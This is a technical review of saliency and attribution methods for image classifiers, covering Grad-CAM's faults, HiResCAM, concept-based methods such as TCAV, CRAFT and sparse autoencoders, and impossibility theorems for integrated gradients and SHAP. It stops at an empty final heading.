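Averaging the gradients assumes that a feature map matters equally everywhere. This assumption is false in many networks, because the layers after the last convolution can treat the same pattern differently at the top and bottom of the picture.

Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, top and bottom, both with activation 1, and the class score is 2 × top + 0 × bottom. The gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to get a weight of 1, so both cells get a value of 1. The bottom cell gets as much colour as the top one, although it has no effect on the score.

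HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

In the example it gives 2 and 0. Two further scores show what else can go wrong, again with both activations at 1:

| Class score | Averaged weight | Grad-CAM, top and bottom | HiResCAM before ReLU, top and bottom |
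|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × top + 0 × bottom | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 × top − 1 × bottom | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |
| 2 × top − 2 × bottom | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

In the middle row, Grad-CAM colours a cell that counts against the class. In the last row the map is blank, although both cells matter.

HiResCAM applies gradient times input to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows those maps, the class score is a constant plus the sum of each activation times its weight, and HiResCAM shows exactly the terms of that sum. This exactness is not guaranteed with several fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that guarantees it for every network.

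Their comparison with human judges shows why the fault is easy to miss. Workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of the same network side by side for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the object's true outline slightly better on average. But HiResCAM was exact by construction in these networks, so the Grad-CAM maps looked better despite being less faithful.

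### A network that cannot use part of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the fault on networks in which part of the image provably cannot affect the output. They began with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are fixed at zero. All other weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

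$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \geq \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\, \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, $h'$ and $w'$ are the height and width after pooling, and $m$ is the image patch beneath the cell. The bound is positive for every patch not completely black, including patches in the half that the network ignores, and it grows with the patch's brightness.

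The theorem is limited because it assumes random weights, which make the weighted sum at a cell as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average over many random networks must be positive wherever a filter responds. This shows that Grad-CAM has no mechanism to prevent it from highlighting areas the network ignores, but a trained network might behave differently.

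Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and they fixed at zero every weight leading out of the bottom nine. Each cell in the remaining rows draws on a wide patch of the image, so much of the lower half could still influence the output. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not. The network still classified images reasonably well, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

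They then made 200 test images with an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. Half were spliced from two photographs, and an image generator produced the rest. For each map they divided the magnitude of the unusable strip by the magnitude of the whole map, where magnitude means the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the average ratio, multiplied by 100:

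| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Spliced images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image when masked by the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the feature map is switched off | 21.0 | 20.8 |
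| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose map best preserves the score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These ratios are not shares of the area. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, so Grad-CAM put much less colour in the strip than such a map would, but the correct score was zero. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM change the image or the network and measure the effect on the output, but they also failed because they still apply one weight to a whole feature map and cannot account for the network using only part of it.

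HiResCAM scored zero, but it made the opposite mistake. It left the bottom 61% of the picture blank because that area lies beneath the nine disconnected rows of cells. More than a third of the image could affect the output but could never receive any colour. A guarantee about cells in the last feature maps therefore does not extend to the pixels underneath them.

The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can mark a region that a competent network does not use. It is less clear how often Grad-CAM misleads on an ordinary VGG, because the weights vary by location without a sharp boundary between used and unused regions.

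### Networks that end in global average pooling

Many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, end with the layers that CAM requires. Grad-CAM's averaging fault disappears at the last convolutional layer of these networks. Global average pooling treats every cell of a feature map alike, so a score such as 2 × top + 0 × bottom is impossible. The gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ in every cell, and averaging it loses nothing. Draelos and Carin proved that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map up to a constant factor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirmed this for CAM and Grad-CAM on eight X-rays. The largest difference was about 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

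The equation for the class score at the start of this section now gives an exact identity:

$$\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j) = Z\,(S_c - b_c)$$

Before ReLU, the values in a Grad-CAM map add up to the class score minus its constant term. The map therefore includes all the evidence that the last layer used and nothing else, which is good for faithfulness. This property resembles the completeness of integrated gradients but needs no baseline.

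The same identity makes the map a poor independent check on the prediction. If a network wrongly reports pneumonia with high confidence, a strong patch of colour will still appear, because a high score requires large positive values somewhere in the map. A doctor who treats the patch as a second opinion counts the same evidence twice. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the position of the evidence does add information, because the total score doesn't determine it. A patch over a label in the corner of the X-ray, for example, would be informative. But the evidence for a false alarm can lie in the lungs, as it does for real disease, and in their data its position was a poor guide to errors.

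The map shown to the user also departs from the identity, because ReLU removes negative values. If a map has two cells with values 5 and −3, the score is only 1 above its constant, but the user sees the 5 and none of the evidence against the class. The maps still depend on what the network learned, since they changed almost completely when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer.

### Similar maps for different classes

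The photograph of the cat and dog is an easy test because the animals are in different places. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) used a harder test in *CASE*. They took ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly and made one map for its first choice of class and another for its second. They then compared the top 5% of pixels in each map. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. They required only that the typical overlap be below 50%.

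Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed this test on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. LayerCAM, which weights each cell by its own positive gradient, failed on ResNet and VGG. Grad-CAM++ failed on only one of those three networks, ResNet, and Score-CAM only on VGG. On DenseNet-201, all five methods passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer, but all except Score-CAM failed when the maps came from the normalisation layer just before pooling. So whether the maps distinguish classes can depend on which layer of the network the user picks.

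The result contradicts the claim that Grad-CAM maps are class-specific, at least when both classes compete for the same object. It does not show that the maps are unfaithful. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, which differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The blue body raises the scores for both species, so the network's last layer has similar weights for them and the maps are nearly identical. Each map correctly shows what supports its class, but users usually want to know why the network chose one bird over the other.

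Finer-CAM changes the question by explaining a difference between scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Gradients of a difference subtract, so the new weights are

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\, \alpha^d_k$$

Suppose a "blue body" feature map has weight 5 for both birds, and a "wing colour" map has weight 2 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala. With $\gamma = 1$ the weights become 0 and 2, and only the wings remain. Zhang and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.6$ and averaged over the three most similar classes. They deleted the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of its closest rival. On a set of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. This measure favours Finer-CAM, which was built to find what distinguishes similar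 classes, and the two methods scored almost the same on an ordinary deletion test.

Williamson and colleagues proposed a related repair, also called CASE. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. This method passed the overlap test on all four networks. Deleting its top pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as deleting Grad-CAM's did. On VGG, however, LayerCAM and Score-CAM produced larger drops; the pixels that separate two classes are not always the ones that contribute most to the score.

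*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends asking why the model chose one class over another whenever classes look alike. The user then has to choose the rival class, much as a user of integrated gradients has to choose a baseline.

### Coarse grids and flat gradients

On a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell covers 256 pixels in a 14-by-14 grid and 1,024 in a 7-by-7 grid. Interpolation makes the enlarged map look smooth but adds no information, so the soft outline of a patch doesn't necessarily match the outline of what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues suggested that their maps missed thin objects such as bicycles because of the low resolution. Zhou and colleagues found that GoogLeNet with a 7-by-7 grid located objects less accurately than their 14-by-14 version, although it classified them better.

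Guided Grad-CAM adds detail, such as the stripes of a tiger cat, but the detail comes from guided backpropagation, and so do that method's faults. Augmented Grad-CAM combines the maps from several transformed copies of the image into one sharper map.

Lucas, Lerma and colleagues point out in *RSI-Grad-CAM* (2022) that Grad-CAM can also suffer from saturation, the problem integrated gradients was designed to solve. Taking gradients of the class score instead of the probability helps, but later layers can still saturate. If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the last feature maps, the score is a linear function of those maps and cannot saturate.

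Integrated Grad-CAM, an earlier fix, averages maps over a series of images between a baseline and the picture. RSI-Grad-CAM uses a similar series. For each cell, it multiplies the gradient by the change in activation from one image to the next, adds up the products, and derives the weights from these totals. Both methods require choosing a baseline, which Grad-CAM does not. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that applying integrated gradients directly to a hidden layer also loses implementation invariance for the network as a whole.

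### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a list of numbers called a token, and its attention layers repeatedly mix information between tokens. It has no feature maps in the original sense, so to apply Grad-CAM, researchers usually arrange the patch tokens back into a grid and treat each position in the list as a feature map. But after several rounds of mixing, the token in the top left corner may carry information from anywhere in the image.

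Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer also requires a new choice of layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* describes six places within a single transformer block from which researchers could take the grid, including the tokens before attention, the attention weights and the output of the block. Each gives the map a different mathematical meaning, and most of the 175 papers in the audit did not fully describe what they had done. Some choices produce a blank map. Many vision transformers classify the image from one extra token that belongs to no patch. In these models, the patch tokens can no longer affect the output after the last attention layer, so their gradients there are zero.

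Chapagai and colleagues avoided that problem by using the tokens that enter the last attention layer, but the maps were still poor. They measured how concentrated the colour was on the chest, where 1 means no more than in a uniform map. For findings that the network reported, the typical value was 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer and 1.55 to 1.67 for a DenseNet. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. *TextCAM* (2025), which attaches words to class activation maps, likewise found that Grad-CAM's weights can be less stable on some transformers because tokens mix.

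## The case for concepts: maps show where a model looked, not what it saw

Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM score locations in an image. Some researchers argue that more accurate scores would not fix the maps' main shortcoming, because a location doesn't show which property of the image at that location affected the output. They prefer to explain predictions by concepts, which are directions or components in a network's activations that match something a person can name, such as "stripes" or "dirt".

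### What a location leaves out

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed that attribution maps show which regions a network relied on but not what it responded to there. They did so after an experiment in which maps did not help people predict how a network would tell kit foxes from red foxes. If a map correctly shows that a network relied on an animal's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether it responded to a pointed tip or a broad base. Location alone can be enough when a network separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, because a map that highlights the snow reveals the fault. Colin and colleagues expected maps to fail when the important regions of two classes look alike.

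Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker called the northern flicker. The map marked the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether the network had relied on their colour, their shape or both. Maps for other birds almost always marked the head or upper body too. In another example, a network estimated people's ages, and the maps marked the eyes of three faces. A concept method suggested that the network had responded to large irises in a child, the visible white of the eye in a young adult, and wrinkles in a person over 60.

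Grad-CAM loses this information by summing over feature maps, which gives each cell the value $\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}$. Suppose one feature map responds to red and another to stripes, and both have activation 1 in the cell over the bird's head. A network that gives them weights of 2 and 0 relies on the colour, while a network with weights of 0 and 2 relies on the stripes. Both networks get a value of 2 in that cell, so their Grad-CAM maps can be identical even if both maps are perfectly faithful.

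Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) had already raised a related complaint in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Each map explains a single picture, so if the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, users can't tell how much ears matter for "cat" in general. They also can't choose a particular property to test, such as stripes.

The best-known example comes from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), in which a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which regions mattered but didn't explain the mistake. CRAFT, the paper's concept method, found that the two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. The training images probably didn't include astronauts' trousers. This explanation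 suggests a specific fault in the training data, which a heatmap highlighting the legs does not. But the researchers chose the labels "dirt" and "ski pants" themselves. CRAFT produces numbers and sample pictures, and a person has to decide what the pictures have in common.

The same paper's abstract criticises attribution methods for "their narrow focus on the most prominent regions of an image". Here "prominent" means important to the model, not visually salient.

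### TCAV: testing a concept that a person chooses

Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

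The next step measures how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$ in the chosen layer, this is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_c(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $h_c$ is the part of the network that turns the activations into the score for class $c$, and $v$ has length 1. Suppose the layer has only two units, the gradient is (3, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

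The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. If it is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. This describes the whole class but uses only the sign of the derivative, so a concept gets a TCAV score of 1 whether it raises the model's zebra score for every picture very slightly or a great deal.

Any set of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in one layer for zebras. If related concepts have similar vectors, researchers can train the linear classifier to separate one directly from the others, for example striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones.

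Users don't need to retrain the network or know its training labels, and 30 pictures per concept were enough in one test. But they have to think of the concept first, and few people would have thought to test a shovel classifier for ski pants.

### ACE: finding concepts automatically

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removes the need to choose concepts in advance. ACE starts by cutting pictures of one class into segments of similar colour and texture. It does this at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. The paper used 50 pictures per class, which gives about 7,250 segments for each class.

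ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and records the activations in a late layer. It groups segments with similar activations into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate concept. It discards segments far from the centre of their cluster, as well as clusters that are too rare. Finally, it calculates a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's segments as the examples.

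For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training pictures and found jerseys in 48 of them. A map of one picture could also have marked a jersey, but a viewer would have had to compare many maps to notice the pattern.

Fel, Picard and colleagues identified several weaknesses in ACE. A segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both dirt and trousers. ACE has to fill the area around an irregular segment with a baseline value, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. The user must also choose a layer, and removing outliers may discard useful information.

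### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

CRAFT begins with images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not. Fel, Picard and colleagues include the misclassified images because they want to explain the model, not the labels. They crop rectangles from the images and enlarge them. Networks are often trained on such crops, so there is no need to fill in the surroundings.

**Finding the concepts.** The activations of $n$ crops in a layer with $p$ channels form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. In a convolutional network, CRAFT first averages each feature map, so grass at the top of a crop counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

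$$\min_{U \geq 0,\, W \geq 0} \frac{1}{2} \lVert A - UW^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The method is non-negative matrix factorisation, which here minimises half the sum of the squared errors. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ represents a concept as a pattern of activity across the channels, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The researchers used 25 concepts.

Suppose a layer has three channels, and the pattern for "dirt" is (2, 0, 1) and the pattern for "trousers" is (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (2, 6, 3) then contains one unit of dirt and two of trousers. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. One can see what a concept means by looking at the crops with the highest values in its column of $U$.

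**Measuring importance.** A concept can help to describe the activations without affecting the prediction. Grass, for example, may be present in many pictures of St Bernards without being a reason for the label. CRAFT therefore multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It does this many times and records how much the output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

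$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}$$

Here $M_i$ is the random multiplier of concept $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. The numerator is the average variance that remains when every multiplier except $M_i$ is held fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, each concept matters only when the other is present, and both indices are 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction. The index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. If $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$, the second concept counts against the class, but the indices are still 0.9 and 0.1.

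Networks tend to merge the activations of a class in their last layers, because the final layer has to separate the classes with a linear rule. This can blend distinct concepts together. If a concept looks confusing, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation on them at an earlier layer. This produces sub-concepts, which the user can split again.

So far the method shows which concepts matter, but not where they are in the image. Mapping a concept requires the gradient of its amount with respect to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation links the pixels to the activations $A$, but no simple formula links $A$ to $U$, because the method finds $U$ by repeated adjustment.

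Implicit differentiation avoids tracing all those adjustments. At the solution, certain equations $F = 0$ must hold. If the activations change slightly, the solution has to change in such a way that the equations still hold, which determines the derivative. With a single concept $w$ and activations $a$, the best amount $u$ satisfies $u\,(w \cdot w) - a \cdot w = 0$ as long as it is positive. Differentiating both terms gives

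$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = \frac{w}{w \cdot w}$$

The general case works the same way with larger matrices. CRAFT can then apply any attribution method to the amount of a concept instead of the class score. For a picture of a chainsaw, it produced separate maps for the engine, the blade, a human head, the vegetation, a pair of jeans and a tree trunk.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues use the network's existing channels as concepts and do not factorise anything. Their method, concept relevance propagation, passes the class score back to the pixels as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected channels:

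$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \mathbb{1}_{k \in \theta} \cdot R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The set $\theta$ contains the units in the selected channels, and the factor $\mathbb{1}_{k \in \theta}$ is 1 for these units and 0 for all others. If $\theta$ contains only a "fur" channel, the map shows where fur contributed to the "dog" score, and its values add up to the channel's total contribution. The maps for all channels in the layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

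The user also needs to know what a channel responds to. A common way to find out is to show the pictures that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead show the pictures in which it received the most relevance, because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, several channels responded to buttons and keys on both laptops and remote controls, so they would have looked redundant based on activation alone. But for "remote control", the round-button channels had positive relevance and the laptop-key channel had negative relevance, while for "laptop" the signs were almost exactly reversed.

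For the northern flicker, the method found channels that the researchers named "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture, mostly on the body, contributed more than any other concept, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. Readers who judge a map by its brightest spot can easily miss that many small contributions over a large area can outweigh a few strong ones.

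Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that treating each channel as one concept is a simplification. One channel in their study responded to the letters in watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. A single concept can also span several channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Networks may represent more features than they have channels, which would explain why one channel often responds to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features by translating the activations into a much longer list of numbers, of which only a few are active at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical example. It represents each image patch by 768 activations $x$, which the autoencoder converts into 8,192 features $z$ and back again:

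$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty of 0.01 times the average size of the features. The first term preserves information, and the penalty pushes most features to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate concept. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the largest features. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used this version, keeping 32 features at a time, to test whether individual features in a model that detects hazards on construction sites represented a worker, an excavator or the spatial relation between them.

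Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that sparse autoencoders solve the same basic problem as ACE and CRAFT. All of them approximate the activations by $UW^\top$, but with different restrictions:

| Technique | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (ACE) | Each row of $U$ selects one concept | A segment cannot combine two concepts |
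| Principal component analysis | The concepts are at right angles to one another | Accurate reconstruction, but a part found in every picture of a class can go unnoticed |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers in $U$ or $W$ | Concepts add up like parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes $U$, with few non-zero values per row | There can be many more concepts than channels |

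An autoencoder can learn from pictures of all classes together, whereas ACE and CRAFT work through one class at a time. Researchers have begun to use autoencoders for practical tasks. For example, *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) applies one to a vision transformer to label organisms' visible traits. How easily people can interpret the learned features is still an open question, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines for vision models.

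Vision transformers mix information across patches, which also causes problems for Grad-CAM, so a feature can be active at one patch because of pixels in another. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that the usual practice of showing the most active patches can therefore misrepresent a feature. They use an attribution method to trace the feature's activation back to the pixels that caused it, and interpret the feature from those pixels.

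### Concept methods still depend on attribution

One objection is that concept methods rely on the same gradients as the maps they are supposed to improve on. TCAV's central quantity is a gradient, measured in the direction of a concept instead of a pixel. Fel, Picard and colleagues make this criticism themselves. Gradients in large networks are noisy, and they expect the noise to get worse the further the chosen layer is from the output. Saturation can also affect TCAV. If the zebra score has stopped rising, the derivative may be close to zero even though stripes had raised the score.

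CRAFT measures the importance of concepts without gradients, using Sobol indices computed by changing the concepts and observing the output. But it uses Grad-CAM to draw its concept maps, so a map of "ski pants" can be as coarse as any other Grad-CAM map and can spread beyond the pixels that matter. These maps can also be made without gradients, by covering parts of the image and recalculating the amount of each concept. Concept relevance propagation inherits the assumptions of LRP.

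Fel, Boutin and colleagues accept the wider point. They describe the importance of a concept as an attribution, with concepts in place of pixels, and adapt integrated gradients and several other methods to this purpose. They also proved that some of these methods are optimal in the layer just before the class scores. In that layer the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and therefore also of the concept amounts that reconstruct them. Suppose

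$$S_c = 5u_1 + 2u_2$$

with $u_1 = 0.1$ and $u_2 = 1$. Removing the first concept lowers the score by 0.5 and removing the second lowers it by 2. Gradient times input gives exactly these values, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Both therefore rank the concepts in the best order for a deletion test. The plain gradient gives 5 and 2, which is the wrong order. TCAV can't rank the two concepts at all in this layer, because both derivatives are positive for every image and both scores are 1.

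The proof does not cover earlier layers, where the score is no longer a simple sum, or any part of the activations that the concepts do not reconstruct. Still, the zero baseline is easier to justify here than in an image, where a black pixel may be part of a blackbird, because an amount of zero means that the concept is absent.

Concept-based explanations replace pixels as the unit of explanation but still rely on attribution. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), describes the change as a move from "where" to "what", but notes that estimating a concept's importance implicitly uses attribution methods. Advocates of concepts therefore have reason to make attribution more faithful, because an unreliable score can put the wrong concept at the top of the list.

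The CRAFT and concept relevance propagation papers present maps and concepts as complementary. A list of concepts for "shovel" describes the class as a whole, but doesn't show which of them the network detected in the photograph of the astronaut, or where. The concept maps connect "dirt" to the lunar surface and "ski pants" to the spacesuit. Without sample crops, the maps would only highlight two regions, so a user needs both to tell that the network had mistaken a spacesuit for winter clothing.

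## The case for testing the model directly

Some researchers would answer most questions about a model without drawing a map. They would change something and measure the effect on the output, as CRAFT does to rank concepts. They argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know how the output would change if the input were different. A doctor may want to know whether a network would still report pneumonia if the X-ray had no watermark, and a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help.

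*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that users cannot in general rely on integrated gradients for such answers. The result covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values, usually with the training data as the baseline.

### Two models with the same attribution

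Suppose two models each take a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second rises as $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - x$. The first model's gradient is 1 along the whole path, while the second's is 3 over the first half and −1 over the second half, which also averages 1. Integrated gradients therefore assigns the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But at the input, raising $x$ slightly raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

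Completeness makes this unavoidable, because a single feature has to receive the whole change in output, whatever happens in between. Two more models show other ways to go wrong:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3x$, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $2 - x$ throughout | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $2x$, then $2 - 2x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

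The models in the second and third rows are identical from 0.5 upwards, but their attributions have opposite signs. The last row has zero attribution, even though its output is the most sensitive to the feature at the input.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with a feature within a distance $\delta$ of the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ of the model $f$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\Phi(f))$. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those for which the alternative is true, the user's specificity and sensitivity are

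$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \left[1 - h(\Phi(f))\right], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. If a user ignores the attribution and guesses, the two add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

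The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question.** If the user asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1, a baseline of 0 qualifies. A black pixel with a black baseline does not, but integrated gradients gives that pixel zero whatever the network does.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It has to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of such pieces, and a large enough network can reproduce any function of this kind. If the user knew that the model was linear, by contrast, the attribution would reveal its behaviour exactly.

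Under these assumptions, every complete and linear method and every decision rule $h$ satisfy

$$\text{Spec}(h) \leq 1 - \text{Sens}(h)$$

The total is therefore at most 1, which is no better than guessing.

The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near the input and any desired attribution $\varphi$. It fixes the behaviour near the input, then adjusts the slope farther away until the output at the baseline produces $\varphi$. Linearity extends this construction to many features, because the model can be a sum of single-feature functions. A rising model and a falling model can therefore share the attribution $\varphi$. The user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, $h(\varphi)$, in both cases, so specificity is at most $1 - h(\varphi)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(\varphi)$.

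The theorem matters for recourse, which means advising a person how to change a decision, because a positive attribution for income does not establish that earning more would raise the chance of a loan. Similarly, low attributions on a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, do not establish that the network ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not guarantee this conclusion, but not that it was false.

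### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem concerns how a decision rule performs on the least favourable model, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to this worst case.

The first is a calculation for very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. For example, with $f(x) = x^2 - x$ and a baseline that is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, the attribution is −0.81, but the slope is 1.

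They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, on topics such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and three contained small images of handwritten digits, clothes or everyday objects. They trained ten networks per dataset and took 20 test examples. To find the true answers, they made copies of each example in which one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether attributions predicted which direction raised the output, and whether they predicted that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

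Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to outputs near the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. Integrated gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but often failed with both.

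The results on tabular data are strong evidence against using integrated gradients or SHAP for this kind of advice. The image results are less relevant to how people use maps, because each test altered a single pixel, while someone reading a map usually asks about a region, such as a watermark or a lung. Altering one pixel hardly affects a classifier, and with smaller alterations the computed output sometimes didn't change. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments didn't test groups.

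The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, so it leaves open whether Grad-CAM could answer the same questions.

### What defenders can reply

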